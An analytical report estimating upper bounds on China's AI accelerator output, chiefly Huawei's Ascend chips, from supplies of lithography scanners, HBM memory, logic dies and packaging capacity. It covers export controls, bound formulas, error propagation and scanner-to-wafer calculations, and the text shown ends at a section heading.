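# Bounding China's AI chip production from lithography, memory, wafer and packaging inputs

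## The problem and the parts of an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix multiplications involved in training and running AI models. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, reports its sales to shareholders. The leading Chinese designer is Huawei, a privately held electronics and telecommunications company in Shenzhen. It sells accelerators under the name Ascend and does not publish how many it makes. There is therefore no official figure for how many AI accelerators China produces in a year, and people outside the industry have to estimate it.

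Their estimates have differed widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, put the number at 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and said the lower figure was far off. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, puts Nvidia's 2025 sales at 4.5 million units. Kessler's number is about 4% of that and SemiAnalysis's about 18%, without adjusting for Huawei's chips being weaker. A year on, Kessler's written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), covered enforcement staff, penalties and tariffs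 but gave no new estimate.

After years of secrecy, Huawei now publishes detailed chip roadmaps, according to TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026). These give the specifications and launch dates of future chips, but the company's remarks on volume are still too vague to yield a unit count. In October 2026, for example, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that he believed Ascend had passed Nvidia in Chinese market share and that Huawei still could not meet domestic demand (DIGITIMES, 2026).

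Outsiders can estimate accelerator production by counting the inputs. Each accelerator needs a certain area of processed silicon, a certain amount of memory and some packaging capacity, and many of the companies that supply these inputs, or the machines used to make them, publish figures. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks logic wafers, memory and packaging for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Tracing how one Ascend chip is made helps show why this is harder for China.

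### Making the logic

A chip factory, or "fab", starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and builds many copies of the same circuit on it. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine, or scanner, projects one layer of the circuit onto the film. Other machines etch that pattern into the material underneath, deposit new material and polish the surface flat. The fab repeats these steps dozens of times to build up the layers.

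The wavelength of the scanner's light largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres and are called immersion scanners because they expose the wafer through a film of water, which sharpens the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print in one exposure a layer that takes a DUV scanner several. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and export controls block Huawei's access to them, as Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* notes. Chinese fabs instead use multipatterning, which builds up each of the finest layers through repeated DUV exposures and etching steps. This works, but it takes more scanner time, costs more and causes more defects. Patel and colleagues consider ASML's NXT:1980, an immersion scanner that the rules of 2025 allowed into China, including some advanced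 plants, fully capable of making 7-nanometre-class chips, and probably finer ones if the manufacturer accepts the losses.

"7-nanometre" here names a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Node names long ago stopped matching any dimension on the chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare nodes. Epoch AI gives 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, the best process in mass production at SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), and 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. Both SMIC and TSMC are foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed.

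SMIC is the leading Chinese foundry and Huawei's main source of new logic. It also makes Huawei's Kirin phone processors and chips for other designers, including Cambricon. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) names Cambricon and Huawei as likely leaders in Chinese AI servers. All of these products are made on the same advanced production lines. Huawei is also building its own fabs. For several years, many of its Ascend chips contained TSMC silicon that Huawei obtained through a company called Sophgo, in breach of export controls.

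Public data on this stage is fairly good for equipment sales but poor for wafer output. ASML, a listed company, reports its sales by region. Chinese customs statistics give imports of chipmaking equipment by category and country of origin, though not by model or buyer. Patel and colleagues note that many Japanese equipment makers draw well over 40% of their revenue from China. These records miss restricted tools, which can reach China through a third country. One of the enforcement cases that Kessler lists is a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, over illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment. There is little public data on what happens once a scanner is inside a fab. SMIC publishes its total capacity and revenue, but not how many 7-nanometre-class wafers it completes or how many of those are for Ascends.

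When the last layer is done, the fab tests the circuits with fine probes, and a saw cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Die size strongly affects how many working dies a wafer yields. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, holds two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, holds two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones from SMIC, since a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's.

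### Making the memory

The logic die does the arithmetic, but in AI work, fetching data from memory often slows it down. Most computers use DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) in separate chips on a circuit board. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of memory cell but stacks the dies. A memory maker processes DRAM wafers, drills thousands of vertical channels through the silicon and fills them with copper. It then grinds the wafers to a thickness of a few tens of micrometres, dices them and stacks the dies eight or twelve high. The stack sits right beside the logic die and connects to it through thousands of very short wires.

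LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones, is cheaper than HBM and far easier for Chinese companies to make, but much slower at moving data. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR, a version of Huawei's new chip, uses something close to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic for HBM. The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of Huawei's 910C, which has the same 128 gigabytes of memory but uses HBM. Another version of the new chip, the 950DT, uses HBM and reaches 4 terabytes per second.

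Nearly all the HBM in Ascend chips up to 2025 came from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms stockpiled enormous quantities of it before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. The main domestic alternative is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), which was founded in 2016 and is China's leading DRAM maker, according to SemiAnalysis. XMC, a smaller company, is also starting up, and Epoch AI models its HBM output at a tenth of CXMT's. Neither company needs to do every step itself. Patel and colleagues describe the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu building capacity to drill and stack CXMT's wafers, so counting only the stacking machines at CXMT would give too low a total.

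There is more public evidence about China's memory supply than about its logic supply. CXMT has applied to list its shares in Shanghai, which requires it to publish its accounts and answer the exchange's questions about them. Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the exchange had resumed its review. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their revenue every month, and analysts who suspect them of passing restricted HBM to China interpret sudden jumps in that revenue as sales of smuggled HBM. Epoch AI converts the excess revenue into gigabytes of HBM at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

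Even so, the origin of the newest memory is unclear. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November 2026 that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the source. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that CXMT and XMC supply enough HBM for about 240,000 units of the 950DT in 2026, which is close to a million stacks at four per unit. The two accounts are consistent only if "volume" means much more than that, or if some of the memory comes from elsewhere.

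### Assembly and testing

A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries dense copper wiring but no computing circuits. The plant fixes this assembly to a base that connects it to the circuit board. The industry calls this process advanced packaging, and Nvidia uses TSMC's version, CoWoS. Joining several dies this way also gets around a limit of lithography, which cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres.

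The complete package then goes through a final test. A bad joint can waste two good logic dies, several good memory stacks and the interposer. A package that passes is an accelerator, called a "unit" from here on.

China is comparatively strong in packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. All three are listed companies, but accelerators are only one of their many lines of work, so their revenue is a weak guide to Ascend volumes. Equipment sales are another rough indicator. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for hybrid bonding (joining dies directly, copper to copper, without solder), rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats this as a noisy signal, and it is even noisier for estimating Ascend volumes because Huawei does not plan to stack logic this way in an Ascend until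 2030. The purchases probably have more to do with phone chips and memory than with current accelerators.

A laboratory can buy a finished unit, open it and identify the dies inside, which is called a teardown. One teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. This is strong evidence of what Huawei was using, so estimates for 2024 and 2025 have to include imported stockpiles as well as output from Chinese factories. A teardown cannot show how many similar units exist.

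### What exactly to count

Huawei's Ascend chips are much weaker than current Nvidia chips, so analysts often convert unit counts into H100-equivalents, based on an Nvidia accelerator that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the Ascend 950, at about 1,000 trillion, counts as half an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, and its totals for 2026 imply a value of about 0.8. The 910C therefore counts for more than the 950 that replaces it, because the 950's gains are in 4-bit arithmetic. H100-equivalents also leave out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to perform worse in practice than their H100-equivalent values suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

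Chip counts can also be ambiguous about the stage of production, because news reports use "chip" for both a die and a packaged accelerator. Huawei's older Ascend 910B contains one logic die, while the 910C contains two. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. That is enough for 2.9 million 910Bs or half as many 910Cs, if every die works and there is enough memory.

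There was often too little HBM for the available logic dies. The same analysts expected SMIC to make enough logic in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, yet they forecast only 805,000 assembled units of both kinds combined, including those with TSMC dies, because Huawei would lack the HBM to finish more. Elsewhere in the article they say that the year's logic could have supported 1,175,000 units, so the size of the surplus is uncertain. Dies without memory go into a die bank and can be made into accelerators a year or two later. Die production in a given year can therefore be well above or below accelerator production.

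Kessler's figure is hard to place on this scale. The sentence quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* refers to Ascend "production capacity" of "at or below 200,000". Perhaps American officials counted only what Chinese fabs could supply and excluded the TSMC dies. That would explain part of the gap, but not most of it, because SemiAnalysis expected so much from SMIC alone.

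The number of accelerators in use in China is different again, because it accumulates over the years. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, before the 805,000 of 2025. The number in use excludes units that have failed or are in a warehouse, and it includes imports. Nvidia's H200 was reaching Chinese customers by July 2026, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress. Chinese companies also rent accelerators in foreign data centres, so a firm such as ByteDance can have more computing power than a count inside China would include.

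Different users need different numbers. Officials who run export controls mostly want to know what China can make by itself. McGuire (2025) told Congress that controls on chipmaking equipment are America's most decisive leverage in the technology competition with China because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied tools. Huawei's output is the obvious test of that claim. Domestic output can also affect licensing decisions. Patel and colleagues, for example, advise Washington to permit better Nvidia chips in China only once Chinese firms can ship a competitive product in significant volume. Forecasters who want to know how large a model a Chinese laboratory could train need the number of accelerators in use, including imported and rented ones. The designers of a possible international agreement on AI chips would have to track all of these numbers, including the dies in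 storage, because a country could stop making logic dies and keep assembling accelerators from its die bank until its memory ran out.

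## How a count of inputs becomes a limit on output

A producer can assemble accelerators only until one input runs out. If each accelerator needs eight memory stacks and the producer has 800, it can make at most 100 accelerators, however many logic dies it has. To estimate the upper limit on a year's output, analysts do this division for every input they can count and take the smallest result.

For one input, the bound B is:

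B = (O + M + D + U) × a × y ÷ r

- O is the opening stock, meaning whatever the producer had in storage when the period began.
- M is the imports that analysts know about.
- D is the known domestic supply.
- U is undetected supply, such as smuggled goods or the output of a factory that outsiders have not found.
- a is the allocation share, the fraction of the input that goes to the accelerators in question and not to other products or customers.
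- y is the yield from the point where the count starts to the finished package. If the input passes through several stages, y is the product of their yields.
- r is the recipe, the amount of the input in one finished unit.

Total output cannot exceed the smallest B:

Output ≤ min(B₁, B₂, B₃, …)

The input with the smallest B is the binding input.

Packaging yield appears in the bound for every input, because a failed package wastes everything in it. Which other yields apply depends on where the count starts. An analyst who starts from logic wafers has to multiply by the number of dies on a wafer and by the fraction of dies that work, while a count of tested dies already includes both. Epoch AI runs the same arithmetic backwards for the big American chip designers, dividing estimated unit sales by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield to work out how many logic wafers the companies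 must have used.

The supply terms should include only inputs that arrive early enough to be in a unit finished by the end of the period. For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI allows five months from wafer start to finished chip. It also treats forecasts of CXMT's HBM capacity as the rate the company reaches in December, not its average for the year. Together, these choices cut the estimate of 2026 Ascend output from domestic HBM by three quarters.

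### An invented example

Suppose a country makes one model of accelerator, with two logic dies and eight memory stacks in each unit. Outsiders have the estimates below for one year. A "slot" is enough packaging capacity to assemble one unit.

| | Logic dies, before testing | Memory stacks | Packaging slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock (O) | 200,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Known imports (M) | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
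| Known domestic supply (D) | 1,800,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Undetected supply (U) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allocation share (a) | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Yield (y) | 50% × 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recipe (r) | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Bound (B) | 270,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 |

Memory gives the smallest bound, so the country can make at most 135,000 units and will have logic dies and packaging capacity left over.

If the logic figure were 20% too high or too low, the logic bound would lie between 216,000 and 324,000 units. Both ends are well above the 135,000 units that the memory supply allows, so more research on the country's logic fabs would not change the limit on output. A 20% error in the memory supply would change that limit by 27,000 units.

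Patel and colleagues forecast a much larger imbalance for China in 2026, with enough logic for over 5 million 910Cs but only about 2 million domestic HBM stacks, which they converted into 250,000 to 300,000 units. Even if their logic figure were ten times too high, memory would still be the limit.

Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A limit calculated from logic wafers alone, assuming all of them could go into accelerators, would have been about eight times too high.

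An input that doesn't currently limit production still needs a rough count, because the limiting input can change quickly. According to Epoch AI, the same four companies used 99% of advanced packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 84% in the fourth. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025.

### When the answer is an upper bound

An upper bound remains valid even if it leaves out an input. If the analyst in the example had never looked at packaging, the limit would still have been 135,000. If packaging had been the scarcest input, that limit would have been higher than what could actually be produced, but still valid as an upper bound. Epoch AI's forecasts assume that HBM limits Huawei's production, and Epoch AI notes that the HBM figures remain valid upper bounds if logic or packaging turns out to be scarcer.

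Leaving out a source of supply is much worse, because the true limit is then higher than the calculated one. The table above assumes that U is zero for every input, which outsiders can rarely check. Huawei's own-brand HBM is hard to account for because Downing could not identify its source. If it comes from a factory or stockpile that analysts have already counted, adding it would count it twice. If it comes from somewhere else, leaving it out makes the bound too low.

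A true upper bound must assume the highest plausible yields, the largest plausible share of the input going to AI chips, and the smallest plausible amount of input per chip. Most published figures, including Epoch AI's HBM forecasts, use middle estimates instead because they are meant to predict the most likely output. Epoch AI's forecasts would still hold as upper limits if packaging ran short, but Huawei could exceed them by getting better yields than Epoch AI expects.

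These calculations do little to establish a minimum output. The country in the example might make 135,000 accelerators or none. It could keep its memory for next year, sell it, or waste it on a packaging line that does not work. To get a minimum from inputs, an analyst has to use the lowest plausible value of every term and assume that the producer uses everything it has. The second assumption is fairly safe for the binding input when demand exceeds supply, as Huawei says it does, but unsafe for the other inputs, which accumulate unused. Finished chips are better evidence of a minimum, since every chip found must have been made.

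### Substitution and redesign

A producer under export controls will try to replace imports with domestic goods, which are harder for outsiders to see. The effect on the bound is simple. Let S be the supply that analysts have seen, so that B = S × a × y ÷ r. Suppose domestic factories also make an unseen amount equal to a fraction s of S. The true bound is then

(S + sS) × a × y ÷ r = (1 + s) × B

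Unseen supply equal to 20% of the counted supply raises the bound by 20%, assuming the unseen goods are as likely as the counted goods to end up in working units. If they are only 60% as likely, the bound is multiplied by 1 + 0.6s, where s is the ratio of unseen to counted supply, so the same 20% raises it by 12%.

The increase stops when another input binds. If the binding input allows B₁ units and the next scarcest allows B₂, this happens when the ratio of unseen to seen supply, s, reaches B₂ ÷ B₁ − 1. In the example, memory allows 135,000 units and packaging 180,000, so unseen memory raises the limit only until it reaches a third of the seen supply, or 500,000 stacks. If it were half the seen supply, memory would allow 202,500 units, but the country could still package only 180,000.

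Slack in the other inputs therefore makes a bound less reliable. On Patel and colleagues' 2026 figures, China could have had about 16 times as much unseen HBM as seen HBM before logic became the limit. Up to that point, every unseen stack would have added to possible output.

A redesign can have the same effect with no new supply. If engineers halve r, the amount of an input each chip needs, the bound doubles, just as it would if supply doubled. Cutting the memory in the example from eight stacks to four raises the memory bound to 270,000, and packaging becomes the limit at 180,000. A redesign is easier for outsiders to detect than a hidden factory if the chip is on public sale, because somebody can buy one and count the stacks.

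### The recipes

Huawei has not published a complete parts list for any of these chips, so the recipes come from several sources. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about Huawei's server system, lists eight memory stacks in the 910C package. *SMC-AI* (2026), which reports a simulation of four trillion atoms on the same chips, lists 128 GB of memory per package, so each stack holds 16 GB. For the older 910B, the market research firm TrendForce (2025) reports one die of about 665 square millimetres and four stacks. For the 950 series, the die areas and stack counts come from Epoch AI, and the memory sizes come from *Ascend 910*, an online reference page that cites Huawei's white paper on the design.

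| Model | Compute dies | Area of each die | Memory | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | about 665 mm² | 64 GB of HBM | 4 of 16 GB |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | about 665 mm² | 128 GB of HBM | 8 of 16 GB |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | about 400 mm² | 96 or 144 GB of HBM | 4 of 24 or 36 GB |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | about 400 mm² | 112 or 128 GB, probably not standard HBM | none |

Each 950 also contains two smaller dies that handle data going in and out of the package. The table omits them, which can only make a bound looser.

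Sources disagree on whether the 950PR belongs in an HBM count. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, called its memory a proprietary, low-cost form of HBM, while Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR. If Epoch AI is right, r for HBM is zero and a count of HBM stacks cannot limit the number of 950PRs. Analysts would then have to derive the limit from logic, packaging or the supply of ordinary DRAM. An upper bound should use Epoch AI's reading because it allows more output.

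The 950DT uses four HBM stacks where the 910C uses eight, but its smaller version needs only a quarter less memory in gigabytes, and its larger version needs more. The right measure depends on what is scarce. For a stockpile of finished HBM, it is the number of stacks of the right type, because the 16 GB stacks in a 910C do not fit the 950DT. For a domestic memory maker, the number of DRAM dies matters more. A 910C with stacks eight dies high contains 64 dies. If Epoch AI is right about the stack height, the 950DT contains 32 in its smaller version and 48 in its larger one.

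The gain also changes when output is measured in H100-equivalents, because a 950 counts as 0.5 and a 910C as about 0.8. A factory that could turn a fixed number of stacks into either chip would make twice as many 950DTs as 910Cs, but the 950DTs would provide only about 25% more computing power in total. With a fixed number of gigabytes, it would make a third more of the smaller 950DTs than 910Cs, but they would provide about a sixth less computing power. A higher bound on units therefore doesn't always mean a higher bound on computing power.

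Recipes can also vary within a model. *Ascend 910* lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 working cores of the main type. Huawei may be selling dies with a few faulty cores as cheaper versions, as chip companies often do. If so, the yield used in an upper bound should count every die good enough for the cheapest version.

When a producer makes several models at once, each input has to cover all of them. For logic dies shared by the 910B and 910C, the condition is:

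(number of 910Bs) + 2 × (number of 910Cs) ≤ available dies

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* found that the 2.9 million dies TSMC supplied would cover 800,000 910Bs and another 1.05 million chips. The numbers fit exactly if the others are 910Cs. At four HBM stacks per 910B and eight per 910C, this mix would need 11.6 million stacks. Whether logic or memory runs out first depends on a guess about Huawei's share of the roughly 13 million stacks that Chinese firms had stockpiled. If Huawei got all of them, logic would run out first. If it got only 80%, as Epoch AI assumes, it would have 10.4 million and memory would run out first. Packaging losses do not affect the comparison, because a failed package wastes dies and stacks in the same proportion.

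### How errors combine

Because the formula multiplies its terms, their errors compound. In the invented memory example, suppose supply could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8 million stacks, the allocation share from 70% to 90%, and the packaging yield from 80% to 100%. The bound is 84,000 units if every term is at its lowest and 202,500 if every term is at its highest. The highest result is 2.4 times the lowest, even though no term varies by more than 20% from the middle of its range.

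The terms are unlikely to all be at their lowest values at once, and Monte Carlo sampling accounts for this. The analyst gives each uncertain term a probability distribution, and a computer draws one value from each, calculates the bound and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the results gives a median and an interval. For 2025 use by American designers, Epoch AI used triangular distributions, which have a lowest value, a highest value and a peak at the likeliest value. It drew each term independently and reported the median with a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results. In the example, this method gives a median of about 135,000 and a 90% interval of roughly 112,000 to 159,000 if each peak is in the middle of its range.

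That interval is less than half as wide as the full range because the three terms are assumed to be independent. A high draw for one term is usually combined with a middling or low draw for another, so the errors partly cancel. If the errors rise and fall together, they don't cancel. In the extreme case, where all three terms are always equally high or low within their ranges, the 90% interval becomes about 98,000 to 179,000. Errors in estimates of Chinese output could easily have a common cause, since many of the estimates come from the same few analysts, and a factory that has learned to run one process well has probably improved at others.

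Unlike errors in supply, errors in the recipe do not shrink when analysts average over more quarters. If the die area for a chip is wrong, every quarter's figure for that chip is wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI estimates die sizes, yields and memory capacities from public specifications, analysts and press reports, and it warns that mistakes in these estimates affect all its results.

With several inputs, the simulation has to take the smallest bound within each draw. Taking the median for each input first and then choosing the smallest gives too high an answer when the ranges overlap. Suppose logic and memory both have a median bound of 200,000 and their errors are independent. Each has an even chance of exceeding 200,000, so there is a 25% chance that both do and a 75% chance that true capacity is below 200,000. When the ranges overlap, better data on either input is useful, even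 the one with the slightly higher median.

The top of a 90% interval is also weaker than an upper bound. Even if every distribution is right, one result in 20 will be above it. Sampling also can't account for a source of supply missing from the model. Epoch AI includes smuggled HBM and describes the estimate as a scenario. That seems fair, because the distribution for a secret trade would be mostly guesswork.

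### One company or a whole country

The allocation share is often the least certain term, especially when the count covers a single company. Few outsiders can see how CXMT divides its HBM among customers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of it in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more chips of their own. These guesses are reasonable, but Huawei's bound is proportional to them. If Huawei's share in 2028 were 80% instead of 65%, it could make 23% more accelerators from CXMT's memory.

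A bound for all of China avoids this guess, because whatever Huawei does not get goes to another Chinese company. The same is true of logic. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have more room for Cambricon as Huawei builds its own fabs, which would change both companies' totals but not the country's. A national count also handles unusual purchasing better. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relayed a report that Huawei had asked some customers to find HBM for their chips themselves. An analyst who tracked only Huawei's purchases would miss that memory. An analyst counting for the whole country would still have to include it, but would not need to decide which company it belongs to.

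A drawback of the national approach is that it requires recipes for every company's chips. Good recipes exist for the main Ascend chips, but there is less information about some of their rivals. One solution is to keep the bound in stacks, gigabytes or square millimetres of silicon and convert it into chips only at the end, using the leanest recipe that any Chinese designer is likely to adopt.

A national count also doesn't show how inputs are split between accelerators and other products. This matters much more for logic, because the same lines make phone processors, than for HBM, most of which goes into accelerators. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. That is a correct upper bound but far too high to be much use, so a national estimate for logic still needs some evidence of how many wafers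 go into phones.

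## From scanner shipments to wafer capacity

A fab cannot finish more wafers than its scanners can expose, so the number of scanners in China limits how many logic chips it can make. Sales of these machines are fairly easy to track. ASML ships about 90% of the world's immersion scanners, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute. The paper's estimates imply a price of roughly $55 million to $80 million per machine, so few can be sold unnoticed. It is much harder to find out how the machines are used once they are in China.

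### Scanner sales to China

ASML publishes how many machines of each type it sells worldwide and how much revenue it earns in each region, but not how many machines of each type go to China. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates American competition with the Chinese Communist Party, supplied the missing figures. It had asked five large toolmakers for sales data: ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Chinese customers paid the five $38 billion in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue. For ASML, the committee calculated China's share of the machines sold:

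| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Dry machines expose the wafer through air and print coarser patterns.

Export rules changed which immersion scanners China bought. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The older NXT:1980i needed an American licence only for certain advanced fabs, such as the SMIC site with the 7-nanometre lines. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero.

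Part of the rise came from shipping backlogged orders. Some toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. The 70% share for 2024 is therefore probably a peak and a poor basis for projecting later years.

Only revenue shares are available for 2025 and 2026. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Politico figures cited in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports an expected share of roughly 20% for 2026. ASML has misjudged this market before, when its chief executive expected China to account for "a bit over 25%" of machine sales in 2025.

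Revenue shares are a poor guide to the number of scanners. In 2024 China bought 59% of ASML's machines but accounted for only 36% of the revenue, because it cannot buy EUV machines, which cost far more than DUV machines. If ASML sells more EUV machines elsewhere, China's revenue share falls even if it buys as many scanners as before. Something similar may have happened in 2026. ASML sold nearly $12 billion of goods and services to China in 2024, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk from a proposed American ban at up to $9 billion. If that is about one year of Chinese sales, China's spending fell by a quarter while its share of revenue fell by almost half.

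Governments can see more than the customs statistics show, because exporters must name the recipient when they apply for a licence. From 2021 to 2024, for example, one unnamed toolmaker applied for 196 American licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, and the Commerce Department approved 110. But most ASML machines ship from the Netherlands without needing American approval, so American licence records are incomplete for scanners.

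### Checking the count of 90

The American Enterprise Institute says that Chinese companies probably acquired close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024. This figure is 70% of the 129 immersion scanners ASML sold worldwide that year, not a count of deliveries.

The calculation is sound because the House Select Committee on the CCP based the 70% on the number of machines rather than their value, and took the world total from ASML's annual report. The committee rounded to whole percentages, so only a count of 90 machines fits, since 89 would have appeared as 69% and 91 as 71%. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about timing, because a scanner sold in December will not expose a production wafer until the next year.

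The ninety scanners are only one year's purchases. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's whole fleet of immersion scanners at "several hundred" but gives no exact count. ASML's figures also exclude machines from other makers, mainly Nikon of Japan, so a strict upper bound would have to add those.

### From scanners to wafers

A wafer goes through the scanner many times before it is finished. Each trip is a pass, and the number of passes determines how many finished wafers a scanner can support:

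wafers per month = N × p × h × a ÷ k

- N is the number of scanners.
- p is the number of wafer passes a scanner makes per hour.
- h is the number of productive hours per month.
- a is the allocation share, here the fraction of scanner time that goes to the advanced logic in question.
- k is the number of immersion passes each wafer needs.

This is the general formula for an input bound, with passes as the input and a finished wafer as the product.

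Most of the scanners China bought in 2024 are in ASML's NXT:1980Fi class, which can process 275 to 330 wafers an hour, according to public figures. The American Enterprise Institute multiplies the lower figure by the 8,760 hours in a year to get a ceiling of 2.4 million passes per machine. At the higher speed, the ceiling would be 2.9 million. Actual output is lower because a scanner stops for maintenance, repeats faulty exposures and sits idle when no wafers are ready. If it makes 250 passes an hour for 600 of the month's 730 hours, it completes 150,000 passes a month, or 1.8 million a year.

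The number of passes per wafer is harder to establish. A 7-nanometre-class logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that a DUV fab has to expose the dozen or so finest layers two to four times each. Twelve layers would then need 24 to 48 immersion passes. Many of the coarser layers can go through dry machines, though a fab may use immersion for some of them. Forty passes is a reasonable middle assumption. In the most pessimistic case, all 80 steps use immersion and the twelve finest layers need four passes each, which gives 68 + 48 = 116 passes. That is probably too many, because the 80 steps may already include some of the repeats.

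The paper also estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as much immersion scanner time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. That ratio can't replace a count of passes unless TSMC's count is known.

The table shows the results if the 90 scanners bought in 2024 did nothing except 7-nanometre-class logic:

| Assumptions | Passes per hour | Hours per month | Passes per wafer | Wafers per month, one scanner | Wafers per month, 90 scanners |
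|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 330 | 730 | 24 | about 10,000 | about 900,000 |
| Middle | 250 | 600 | 40 | 3,750 | about 340,000 |
| Many passes | 250 | 600 | 116 | about 1,300 | about 116,000 |

Only the top row comes close to a true upper bound, and its value is nearly eight times that of the bottom row. Most of the difference comes from the number of passes, so a reliable mask list for SMIC's process would narrow the range more than better data on ASML's machines would.

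The American Enterprise Institute concludes that the 90 scanners could sustain "several million" 7-nanometre-class wafer starts, apparently per year. The middle row gives a similar figure, about 4 million a year. With 116 passes per wafer, the total would be 1.4 million. All of these figures are what the scanners could support if every other machine in the fab kept up and the scanners did no other work.

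### Could the fleet print millions of AI dies?

The same paper says that China's existing immersion scanners will "almost certainly" be able to print Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C. The paper quotes yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. At that pessimistic yield, each wafer would provide about 16 working dies, and Huawei would need about 100,000 wafers a year, or 8,300 a month.

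In the middle case, three scanners could expose that many wafers. If each wafer needed 116 passes, it would take seven. China bought about 90 scanners in 2024 alone, so the claim is right by a wide margin.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough logic for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which at two dies each is more than 10 million dies. At 16 working dies per wafer, making 10 million dies in a year would take about 52,000 wafers a month and between 14 and 41 scanners. Even 41 scanners would be less than half the number China bought in 2024.

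Scanner supply is therefore very unlikely to limit China's AI chip production in 2026. Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity are far below what the scanners would permit, so the limit must come from other equipment, poor yields, a shortage of suitable fab space or competing demand for the same machines.

Other equipment matters because multipatterning adds etching and deposition steps as well as exposures. ASML told the House Select Committee on the CCP that its DUV machines could reach 3 to 5 nanometres only in combination with advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the yield would probably be "economically unjustifiable". SMIC has so far been willing to pay more than a commercial foundry would. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's. High costs may deter a company that has to make a profit, but they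 don't physically limit production at one with state support.

### Where the scanners work

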